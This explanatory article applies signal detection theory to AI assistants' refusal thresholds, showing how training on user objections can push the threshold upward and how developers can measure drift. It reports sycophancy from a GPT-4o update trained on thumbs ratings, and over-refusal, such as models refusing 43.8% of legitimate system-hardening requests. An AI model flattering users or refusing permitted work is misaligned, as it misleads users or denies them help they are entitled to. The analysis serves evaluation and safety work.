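# How refusal thresholds drift when AI models learn only from users who object

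## Refusals, user objections and the four possible outcomes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes refuse a request, meaning they withhold help because the request looks harmful. An assistant's refusal threshold is the degree of apparent harmfulness above which it refuses. Developers choose roughly where that threshold sits when they train the assistant, but they continue training it after release, partly on users' reactions. Reactions about refusals come mostly from users whose harmless questions were refused, since someone who got help with a fraud has no reason to complain. An assistant that learns from complaints can therefore end up with a threshold nobody chose. Signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to work out where that threshold will be. Psychologists have used the theory since the 1950s and medical researchers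 since the 1970s.

### Where a refusal comes from

The language model usually writes the refusal itself. During training, the developer rewarded it for declining certain requests, and it learned to decline similar ones too. Its refusal threshold is spread across billions of learned parameters, so the only way to estimate it is to observe what the model does.

A refusal can also come from a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies and steps in when one looks dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put such classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they passed flagged queries to a less capable model and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. At first the company blocked almost everything in biology, a choice it defends in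 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) by arguing that misuse there could be catastrophic. Rerouting is milder than a flat refusal because the user still gets an answer, but both reflect a decision that the request looks too risky to help with in full.

Real assistants can do more than comply or refuse. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted about 2.4 million replies from 13 models into six kinds. Under vaguely worded system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation), the models complied 46% of the time, refused 14.5% of the time and asked for clarification about a third of the time. A yes-or-no analysis of refusals groups clarifying questions with full compliance, so any conclusion based on it could mistake a shift from refusing to asking questions for a shift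 to complying.

### From a user's reaction to a changed assistant

An objection here is any sign that a user is dissatisfied with a reply. Some users press a thumbs-down button, some appeal if the product allows it, and many just type another message. These follow-up messages carry the most information but are the hardest to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a scheme with four kinds of negative follow-up: the user rephrases the request, points out that the reply was wrong, points out the error and corrects it, or asks for something missing. After a refusal, many users probably rephrase, for example by repeating the request and adding "it's for a novel".

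In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) carried out every step from interpreting users' follow-up messages to retraining an assistant. They started with WildChat, a large collection of logged conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% expressed no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A second language model graded users' satisfaction with each earlier reply on five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the ambiguous middle level and kept some 186,000 replies, each with a grade y from 1 to 4.

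Those grades trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts how good a reply is. This one reads the conversation, the request and the reply, and estimates three probabilities: that the grade exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2 and that it exceeds 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3),

which is just the expected grade. A reply with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. Once the reward model exists, the developer no longer needs a user to react. It scores replies to requests that nobody has complained about, and a few complaints can thereby influence a great many decisions.

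In the last step, the assistant wrote eight replies to each training prompt, the reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. A training method called direct preference optimisation then adjusted the assistant to make the better-scored reply more likely relative to the worse one. Suppose two of the eight replies to a borderline prompt are refusals. If training on angry follow-ups has led the reward model to score refusals low, a refusal will tend to be the lower-scored reply in the pair. The assistant will then refuse this request and others like it slightly less often, so its refusal threshold shifts even though nobody has adjusted it directly.

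Peng and colleagues noticed that users respond negatively even when the model was right to refuse. Liu and colleagues read through prompts that had led to positive feedback and found that users also praised models for not refusing improper requests.

Companies run versions of this chain on live products. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji, which happens to roughly one message in a thousand. They could have used thumbs ratings, the sentiment of the next message, or whether the user came back the next day. Their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, since people rarely send hearts after a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a second reward model, trained for safety, to counteract this.

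OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update combined several changes, so the ratings may be only part of the cause, and flattery is not refusal. But it is a case in which user ratings helped change a deployed model's behaviour in a way its developers did not intend.

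### The four outcomes

Whether a refusal was right depends on the request. A request is harmful if a well-informed judge would conclude that the assistant should refuse it under its policy, and benign if the judge would conclude that the assistant should answer it. The assistant can refuse or answer either kind of request, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The assistant refuses | The assistant answers |
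|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal (a "hit"). A user wants a text message that poses as his grandmother's bank and asks for her PIN. The assistant declines. | Missed harm (a "miss"). A user wants to hide a tracking app on his girlfriend's phone and describes the phone as his own. The assistant gives the steps. |
| **Benign request** | False refusal (a "false alarm", also "over-refusal"). A parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. The assistant declines. | Benign request answered. A user asks what a high cholesterol reading on a lab report means. The assistant explains. |

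Signal detection textbooks call the bottom-right cell a "correct rejection" because the decision-maker has correctly rejected the idea that a signal is present. With refusals, the signal is harm, so a "correct rejection" confusingly means that the model answered a harmless question.

The definition also depends on the policy, not the user's intentions. Anthropic still reroutes requests in virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. When this blocks an honest vaccine researcher, the refusal is correct by the table's definition, but the researcher has good reason to object.

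### Two curves and a threshold

Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* starts with a walker on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps, sees what might be an outline, and has to decide whether someone is there. The theory supposes that the walker's brain combines this evidence into a single number, which is higher on average when someone is there than when the street is empty, and that the walker decides "yes" when the number passes a threshold.

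For refusals, the number is how harmful a request appears. Its values form a bell curve for benign requests and a second bell curve, further to the right, for harmful ones. The curves overlap because some benign requests sound alarming and some harmful ones are well disguised. The assistant refuses any request to the right of its threshold. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that errors on this account are not guesses. A benign request that lands above the threshold did look harmful. A classifier may actually compute such a number, but for a language model's own refusals it is a modelling assumption. Gupta and Tanwisuth, who apply the theory this way, warn that it describes how refusals are distributed across safe and unsafe requests and does not directly measure what the model can recognise.

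Two quantities fix the picture. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, counted from the point midway between the centres. A higher c means fewer refusals. Put zero at the midpoint and give both curves a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful curve centres on d′/2 and the benign curve on −d′/2. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the assistant refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of benign requests that it refuses. Each is the area of its curve to the right of c:

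H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The inverse function, z, turns a share back into standard deviations, so z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and adding them gives c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]. We can therefore calculate d′ and c from the two rates, provided the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Wixted notes that real data often don't quite meet these conditions.

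Cruder measures confuse how well someone can tell two things apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted compares two people in a memory test for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the earlier faces but also 50% of the new ones. Average accuracy is 84% for the first person and 74% for the second, even though d′ is 2.0 for both. The second person's accuracy is lower because they are more willing to call a face familiar, not because their memory is worse.

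### A worked example

An invented assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful (the base rate, π). Its sensitivity is d′ = 3 and its threshold starts at c = 0.5. Of the users it refuses, 20% object, whether or not the refusal was right. A missed harm counts 22 times as much as a false refusal, a ratio chosen so that a threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest total weighted error. Results computed from these assumptions are derivations, not measurements of any real system.

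At the starting threshold,

H = Φ(1.5 − 0.5) = Φ(1.0) = 84.1%

FA = Φ(−1.5 − 0.5) = Φ(−2.0) = 2.3%

The assistant therefore refuses 841 of the 1,000 harmful requests and answers 159. It also refuses about 2,250 of the 99,000 benign requests. (Landy measures the threshold from the centre of the benign curve, so this threshold would be 2.0 on that scale.) The next table varies one quantity at a time.

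| d′ | c | H | FA | Missed harms | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 67 | 6,614 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 159 | 2,252 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 309 | 615 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 0.6% | 67 | 615 |

With d′ held at 3, moving the threshold c reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Raising c from 0.5 to 1.0 prevents more than 1,600 refusals of benign users but lets through 150 more harmful requests. Raising d′ to 4 reduces both errors, but that requires an assistant that is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, which changing the threshold can't achieve.

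The invented assistant refuses 3.1% of all requests, which is higher than the rates Liu and colleagues found in real conversations, about 2.5% of replies in one collection and under 1% in WildChat. A d′ of 3 is somewhat generous, since Gupta and Tanwisuth measured an average of about 2.4. But their test included harmless requests written to sound dangerous, and ordinary traffic is probably easier to sort.

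The 20% objection rate is the weakest assumption. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the share of refusals between replies that drew negative feedback and randomly chosen replies, which suggests that refused users may not be especially likely to object. But each group had only 1,000 turns, with roughly 25 refusals per group in the first collection and fewer than ten per group in WildChat, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference. A lower rate would reduce the number of objections without changing what users ask for when they object.

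At 20%, the refused users send about 620 objections, roughly 450 from people with benign requests and 170 from people with harmful ones. In all 620, the user asks for fewer refusals, whether they wanted a safe dose for a child or a fake message from a bank. If the training process receives only these objections, how does c change?

Drift is a change in the refusal threshold that training updates cause without anyone having decided on it. A lower refusal rate can be an improvement. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 to separate benign from risky requests more finely, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content. Drift therefore isn't necessarily harmful, since an assistant that starts out refusing too much could drift towards a better threshold.

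## Measuring a model's refusal threshold and noticing when it moves

To detect drift, a developer needs one estimate of c from before an update and another from after it, with only the model changed. The developer collects harmful and benign test requests, counts how many of each the model refuses, applies a small correction to the counts, calculates d′ and c, and repeats the same test after every update.

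### Building the test and counting refusals

The test needs both harmful and harmless requests. Wixted calls leaving one kind out a surprisingly common mistake. Someone who says they recognize all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of them and say yes to every face. Similarly, an assistant that refuses every request on a list of harmful ones may be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or may simply refuse everything.

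Public collections are a convenient starting point. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. Gupta and Tanwisuth assembled 850 requests from these two, 600 harmful and 250 benign. A developer who borrows such a collection should check its labels against the assistant's own policy. A public collection might label a question about growing a virus as benign even though the assistant's policy is to refuse it. Unless someone corrects the label, the test will record a false refusal every time the assistant follows that policy.

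The share of harmful requests in the test doesn't have to match real traffic, because H uses only the harmful requests and FA only the benign ones. If 1% of real requests were harmful, a sample that matched traffic would need 20,000 requests to include 200 harmful ones.

Small tests often produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and neither has a finite z-value. A model that refused none of the benign requests would come out with an infinite d′. The log-linear correction prevents this by adding 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total:

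H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

FA = (benign requests refused + 0.5) / (benign requests + 1)

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that advocates of this correction apply it whether or not a rate is extreme. In their own example, they replace only rates of 0 and 1 because that was the more common convention, but they report that this method biases the estimate of sensitivity and may work less well.

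Suppose an invented test has 200 harmful and 400 benign requests, and the model refuses 168 of the harmful ones and 9 of the benign ones. Then

H = 168.5 / 201 = 0.838, so z(H) = 0.99

FA = 9.5 / 401 = 0.024, so z(FA) = −1.98

d′ = 0.99 + 1.98 = 2.97

c = −½(0.99 − 1.98) = 0.50

After an update, the model refuses 150 of the same harmful requests and 4 of the same benign ones. H is 0.749 and FA is 0.011, with z-values of 0.67 and −2.28, so d′ = 2.95 and c = 0.81. The model separates the two kinds of request about as well as before, but a request has to look more harmful before the model refuses it.

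A large-sample approximation gives c a standard error of about 0.09 in the first test and 0.10 in the second. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the change would be about 0.13. The rise of 0.31 is more than twice that, so it is probably real, though not by a wide margin. The test would have to be about six times as large for a rise of only 0.1 to exceed two standard errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false refusals, so adding benign requests would help more than adding harmful ones. Reusing the same requests in both tests also helps, because some of the luck in choosing them cancels out.

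Models don't always give the same answer twice, which adds more noise. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took requests that a model had refused once, leaving out those from the harmful collections, and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these requests drew both refusals and answers. These shares depend heavily on how one treats replies that the judges disagreed about, but they are a good reason to send each test request several times.

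Repeating the same test means keeping the system prompt, the method of recognising refusals and the temperature fixed. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures. Cacioli had expected temperature to move only the threshold, but it also changed measured sensitivity. The test requests must also stay out of the training data, or the model may learn to handle those particular requests without changing how it treats others.

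### Why fewer complaints can mean two different things

Complaints and refusal totals arrive without any of this effort, so it is tempting to monitor those instead. But both can fall when the assistant gets better at recognising harm, and both can fall when it simply refuses less. The refusal rate combines H and FA into one number:

refusal rate = πH + (1 − π)FA

Many combinations of d′ and c give the same result. The next table shows the calculated effects of two possible updates on the running example of 100,000 requests.

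| | d′ | c | H | FA | All refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 3 | 0.5 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 3,093 | 159 |
| Higher threshold | 3 | 0.8 | 75.8% | 1.1% | 1,820 | 242 |
| Mostly better sensitivity | 3.5 | 0.6 | 87.5% | 0.9% | 1,804 | 125 |

Both updates cut refusals by about two fifths, and objections fall by the same proportion if refused users remain equally likely to object. A dashboard of refusals and complaints would therefore look almost identical for both, even though the first update lets through 83 more harmful requests than before and the second lets through 34 fewer.

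Complaints can also fall for reasons unrelated to refusal decisions. The assistant may decline more politely, the users it refused most often may have left, or the company may move the feedback button.

H and FA together separate the two explanations:

| H | FA | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The threshold c rose, so the model refuses less |
| Rises | Rises | The threshold c fell, so the model refuses more |
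| Rises | Falls | Sensitivity d′ improved |
| Falls | Rises | Sensitivity d′ worsened |

The threshold and sensitivity often change together, and the z-values show how much each changed. A pure change of threshold moves z(H) and z(FA) by the same amount in the same direction, while a pure gain in sensitivity raises z(H) and lowers z(FA) by the same amount. In the small test above, z(H) fell by 0.32 and z(FA) by 0.30, so the change was almost entirely in the threshold. Equal changes in z can look unequal as percentages. When c rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the running example, H drops by more than eight points and FA by little more than one, although both have moved by 0.3 standard deviations.

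If H holds steady while FA falls, d′ rises and c rises by half as much. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier may fit this pattern, but confirming that would require its hit rates from before and after the change.

A changed threshold and declining sensitivity need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold has changed, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. Similarly, if an assistant's threshold has drifted, more training in recognising harmful requests might not fix the problem.

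Overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests in the test, so it can't replace the two rates. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that assesses building damage, makes this point about benchmarks with many severely damaged buildings. A model that flags damage more readily can score higher on them even if it has become no better, or has become worse, at telling damaged buildings from sound ones. Accuracy on the 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest has the same weakness, since a model that refused all of them would be right 71% of the time.

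### Evidence that a threshold can move by itself

In theory, c can change while d′ stays the same, but language models may not behave this way. Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment is the most direct evidence on refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt. "Refuse" prompts prioritized preventing harm, "answer" prompts direct help, and other families stressed clarifying questions, evidence or safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings per level.

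The average threshold, c, was 0.302 under "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and it was higher under "answer" prompts for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, roughly the average in the experiment, a model would refuse 82% of harmful requests and 6.7% of benign ones at the lower threshold, and 74% and 4.0% at the higher one. The researchers report effect sizes as partial η², the share of the variation in a measure that one factor explains after accounting for the other factors. For the family of prompt, partial η² was .286 for c and .080 for d′.

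The effect on d′ was small, with averages of 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts, but this gap was not much smaller than the one in c. The change in c was more consistent across models, while d′ rose for some and fell for others. More detailed prompts produced a clearer difference between the two measures. Average c fell from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.363 under explicit prompts with a fallback rule, while d′ barely changed (2.36 and 2.41).

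Ten of the models, all open-weight, received all 850 requests. The three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 because of the cost, which is far too few to measure any one of them precisely. The main finding also held for the ten open models alone, with a partial η² of .360 for c and .063 for d′.

These shifts came from instructions, though, so a developer can reverse them by deleting the instructions. Drift requires training to shift the threshold by changing the model's parameters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that training can do this, although they studied decisions to act, not decisions to refuse. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help or hurt.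 A model's sensitivity is how steeply its rate of "yes" answers rises with that score, and its threshold is the score at which the curve fitted to those answers reaches 50%.

Dong and colleagues measured 44 open models this way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had thresholds on opposite sides of zero. One tended not to act (+2.18), and the other tended to act (−1.10). The threshold can evidently change considerably between versions of a model.

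The researchers then tried to move the threshold deliberately, on far fewer models. Their first method was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it generates a reply. On a separate test of when to use tools, steering shifted all five models in the main experiment towards acting. In a wider group of sixteen models, eleven shifted significantly, but only four of those also passed both control checks. The researchers chose the main experiment's steering strengths from those that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so that experiment can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

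Their second method, distillation, is more relevant to drift because it changes the model permanently. They trained each of four models to reproduce the answers of its own steered copy. Qwen3-8B's threshold fell from +2.33 to −2.11, and the other three models also became readier to act. None showed a significant change in sensitivity, but the data for two were too noisy to rule out a modest change. A control that used a random pattern in place of the steering pattern moved the threshold at most a fifth as far.

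Much of the shift on the original questions came from a stronger preference for the word "yes". When the researchers reworded the questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. But the models also became more inclined to act in two tests that had no yes-or-no answer, and for the two models examined closely, a preference for "yes" couldn't explain all of that increase.

Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity in all four models and also moved the threshold. So the effect of training on a model's threshold and sensitivity depends on the signal it receives. An experiment on humidifiers can't show whether training on complaints about refusals would produce models more like the steered copies or more like those trained on correct answers.

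### What can distort the measurement

When a product has both a model and a separate classifier, a single refusal rate combines the decisions of both. Jordan separated them using the records that providers return with each reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of more than 1,300 benign requests that look harmful, the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of requests and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for about 74% of what would normally be counted as the model's over-refusal. Two of the six models Jordan screened had no classifier blocks, so comparing total refusal rates across models partly compares their classifiers.

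Ignoring the classifier's blocks creates the opposite error, making the refusal rate look too low. On HarmBench, Opus 5 refused only 59.7% of the requests in writing, but the classifier had already stopped another 34.6%. Together they caught about 94%, and the model refused about 91% of the requests that reached it.

Feedback training changes the model, while developers may retune the classifier separately. If the model starts refusing less in the same month that the classifier becomes stricter, the combined refusal rate may not change. The safest approach is to measure both the whole system as users see it and the model alone. A developer can measure the model alone by switching off the classifier, but an outside tester has to compare only the requests that reached the model in both rounds of testing.

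Partial help raises the same problem as clarifying questions. If an update teaches a model to add safe alternatives to its refusals and the scoring counts those replies as answers, c appears to rise even though the model gives no more dangerous help. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) shows how much this scoring choice can matter. Four models predicted whether they would refuse various requests and then received them. With partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. With only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 dropped to 56.8% and Llama barely changed, at 79.7%.

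Gupta and Tanwisuth count safe alternatives as non-refusals, but the AI judge they used to classify replies was poor at recognising them. It agreed with a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals but on only 5 of 27 replies that offered safe help. An easy precaution is to calculate c twice, counting partial refusals first as answers and then as refusals. If c rises only under the first rule, the model has probably changed how it declines.

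The simplest way to recognise refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help", but this can overcount or undercount them. On Jordan's full set of 7,664 requests, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two AI judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which declined in a more conversational way, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. An update that changed only a model's wording could therefore look like drift. AI judges also make mistakes, but they depend less on particular phrases. The judges and the test requests should stay the same from one measurement to the next.

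Some tests have become too easy to show much. Of XSTest's 250 benign requests, the six models refused between one and seven (0.4% to 2.8%). With so few refusals, going from one false refusal to none raises c by 0.18, more than half of the shift in the small example above. Wixted attributes frequent rates of 0 or 1 to problems with the procedure, such as a test that is much too easy. He recommends fixing those problems first, then applying a standard correction to the few extreme rates that remain. Newer collections leave more room to detect a change. On one called FalseReject, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the benign requests.

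When a model gets a perfect score on an easy test, its d′ reflects the size of the test more than the model's ability. With the log-linear correction, a model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 benign requests gets a d′ of 3.57, while one that makes no mistakes on 200 harmful and 400 benign requests gets 5.83. Values of d′ from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

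The two bell curves may also differ in width, which is harder to see. Cacioli compared the widths by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several thresholds and measuring the slope of the line. Equal widths give a slope of 1, but Cacioli found slopes of about 0.52 to 0.84, which means the "signal" curve was wider. The signal in that study was a correct answer to a factual question, so the curves for harmful and benign requests could differ from these.

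If harmful requests did have the wider curve, raising the threshold would increase the measured d′ as well as c. With a slope of 0.7 and curves whose centres are 3 benign standard deviations apart, moving the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5, measured from the centre of the benign curve, lowers H from 75.8% to 63.7% and FA from 2.3% to 0.6%. The standard formulas would then give a rise in c from 0.65 to 1.08 and in d′ from 2.70 to 2.85, although the model tells harmful from benign requests exactly as well as before. The rise in d′ might falsely reassure a developer worried about drift.

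Stanislaw and Todorov explain that detecting unequal widths takes several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, each from a different threshold. With a classifier that produces a numerical score, a developer can try several cut-offs. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is to run the test under several system prompts, some more cautious than others, though the prompts may also change sensitivity a little.

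Finally, a model may have no single threshold. Campbell, Kale and colleagues, in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 real requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused legitimate requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a computer harder to attack. They also refused more often when users said they had authorisation.

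A model may refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests because its threshold is lower in that field, or because the keywords make benign requests look more harmful even though its threshold is the same everywhere. Refusals of legitimate requests give only the false-alarm rate, so telling these explanations apart would also require testing the model on harmful requests from the same field.

Pooling topics can distort both d′ and c. For example, two topics of equal size, each with a d′ of 3 but with c values of 0 and 1, give a pooled d′ of about 2.7 and a pooled c of about 0.45. If an update then moved both thresholds to 0.5, the pooled d′ would rise to 3 even though the model had become no better at recognising harm, and the pooled c would barely change. In the first topic, however, the refusal rate for benign requests would fall from 6.7% to 2.3%, and the share of harmful requests that got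 through would rise from 6.7% to 15.9%. Detecting these changes would require measuring each topic separately, with a few hundred test requests per topic.

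## Deciding where the threshold should sit when harmful requests are rare

Measuring c locates the threshold, but whether it is in a good place depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse it is to help with one than to turn away a benign user. From those two quantities and d′, a short derivation gives the threshold with the least expected harm.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose that a request, judging by how it looks, has probability q of being harmful. Refusing it costs (1 − q) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false refusal. Answering it costs q × M, where M is the cost of a missed harm. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

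q / (1 − q) > F / M

In the running example, M is 22 times F, so the assistant should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 23 chance (about 4.3%) of being harmful.

Bayes' rule splits the left-hand side into the rarity of harm in general and the appearance of this particular request:

q / (1 − q) = π / (1 − π) × L

L is the likelihood ratio, the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the benign curve at the point where the request falls. Substituting this into the inequality gives the rule to refuse when

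L > (1 − π)/π × F/M

For two bell curves of equal width, L = e^(d′x), where x is the request's position counted from the midpoint between the curves. Taking natural logarithms then gives the best threshold:

c* = ln[(1 − π)/π × F/M] / d′

In the running example the product in brackets is 99 × 1/22 = 4.5. Its logarithm is 1.50, and dividing by 3 gives c* = 0.50.

The best threshold is higher when harmful requests are rare and lower when missing one does more harm. Landy illustrates the conflict with airport baggage screeners and radiologists, who rarely see a bomb or a tumour but can cause a disaster by missing one. The two effects add on the scale of c, so a harm ten times rarer and ten times worse calls for almost the same threshold.

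### Most refusals can be false at the best threshold

At c = 0.5, only 841 of the invented assistant's 3,093 refusals are correct, yet any other threshold would give a higher total loss. Nearly three in four refusals are mistakes because there are 99 benign requests for every harmful one, so refusing 2.3% of the benign requests produces more refusals than refusing 84% of the harmful ones.

The assistant would need a threshold of about 0.95 for half of its refusals to be correct. That would let through about 130 more harmful requests and raise the total cost by about 24%. So a threshold isn't necessarily too strict just because most refusals are wrong.

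Some developers accept false refusals on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though the company knows they are probably benign. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it acknowledges that many users have called the safeguards overly broad. Those users may be right, but we can't tell from their complaints without some estimate of π and of the harm each kind of error causes.

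It is more useful to ask what a small change would buy. At c = 0.5, lowering the threshold slightly stops one more harmful request for every 22 additional benign ones refused. A developer who finds that a bad bargain should raise the threshold. The same reasoning gives the cost ratio that any threshold implies:

M/F = (1 − π)/π × e^(−d′c)

At c = 1.0 the implied ratio is about 5. If training pushed the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, the assistant would behave as though a missed harm were 5 times as bad as a false refusal, rather than 22 times as bad, even though nobody had decided the harm was less serious.

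### How much the inputs matter

The next table gives the best threshold for other base rates and costs, again for 100,000 requests and d′ = 3. All of its figures are derived.

| π | M/F | c* | Correct refusals | Missed harms | False refusals | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 0.50 | 841 | 159 | 2,252 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 1.27 | 59 | 41 | 278 | 83% |
| 10% | 22 | −0.30 | 9,639 | 361 | 10,320 | 52% |
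| 1% | 5 | 1.00 | 693 | 307 | 623 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.00 | 934 | 66 | 6,657 | 88% |
| 1% | 1,000 | −0.77 | 988 | 12 | 23,064 | 96% |

Each row shows the best threshold for its inputs, yet the share of false refusals still ranges from 47% to 96%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the best threshold lets through 41% of harmful requests. Many people would find that hard to accept, and those who do probably consider one missed harm worse than 22 false refusals.

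Rough inputs are often good enough. A twofold error in π moves c* by only 0.23, and total loss changes slowly near the optimum, so a threshold 0.1 too high or too low adds less than 2%. But if the error were tenfold and π were really 0.1%, an assistant that stayed at c = 0.5 would incur more than twice the minimum loss.

### Why objections give the wrong base rate

A learner that estimates π from objections can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If it treats all 620 objections in the running example as correct, it counts no harmful requests, so its estimate of π falls towards zero and c* rises without limit.

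About 27% of those objections concern harmful requests. People also often appeal account bans that the company then upholds. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 such appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals (Anthropic, 2026). Bans differ from refusals, and the company is judging its own decisions, but a system that treated every appeal as proof of a mistake would very often be wrong.

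Careful labelling alone doesn't solve this. Suppose experts correctly labelled all 620 requests, and the developer took 27% as the base rate for all traffic. The formula would give c* = −0.70, and the assistant would refuse about a fifth of benign requests. The assistant had selected the 620 requests because they looked harmful, so the harmful share among them is a poor estimate of the share in ordinary traffic. Estimates of π based on objections can therefore be too high or too low, but a training process that accepts every complaint as correct always underestimates π and sets the threshold too high.

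### What developers can learn about the base rate

The direct way to estimate π is to have people judge a random sample of requests, whether or not the assistant refused them. If π is 1%, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 50 harmful requests. The estimate will usually fall between 0.7% and 1.3%, which places c* between about 0.4 and 0.6. If π is 0.1%, the same sample will contain about five, and the plausible range for c* widens to roughly 1.0 to 1.65. Anthropic had the same difficulty with an early set of classifiers, when a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in 5,000 conversations.

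Reviewers' mistakes can distort the recommended threshold more than a small sample can. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of benign requests as harmful, a true base rate of 0.1% would look like 1.1%, and the recommended threshold would drop from 1.27 to about 0.47. A second review of everything labelled harmful would help, but sampling more requests wouldn't, because the error would recur at the same rate.

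A developer could instead work backwards from the overall refusal rate, using H and FA from a test:

π = (refusal rate − FA) / (H − FA)

With the running example's figures, this gives exactly 1%. In practice, the result depends heavily on FA. A test with 400 benign requests might put FA anywhere between 0.8% and 3.7%. With a refusal rate of 3.1%, the estimate of π could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%.

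Published figures mostly count what a safeguard flagged, so they include false alarms and leave out harmful requests it missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a production-grade version of Anthropic's weapons-related classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. Correct refusals can't exceed that share, so if the system catches at least half of the harmful requests it is meant to catch, those requests make up no more than 0.1% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, gives the company's estimate that Fable 5's restrictions on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Neither figure covers fraud, stalking or the many other things an assistant may refuse.

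An accident at Anthropic produced a rare count of requests that no biology filter had blocked. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations in the review could have served both good and bad uses.

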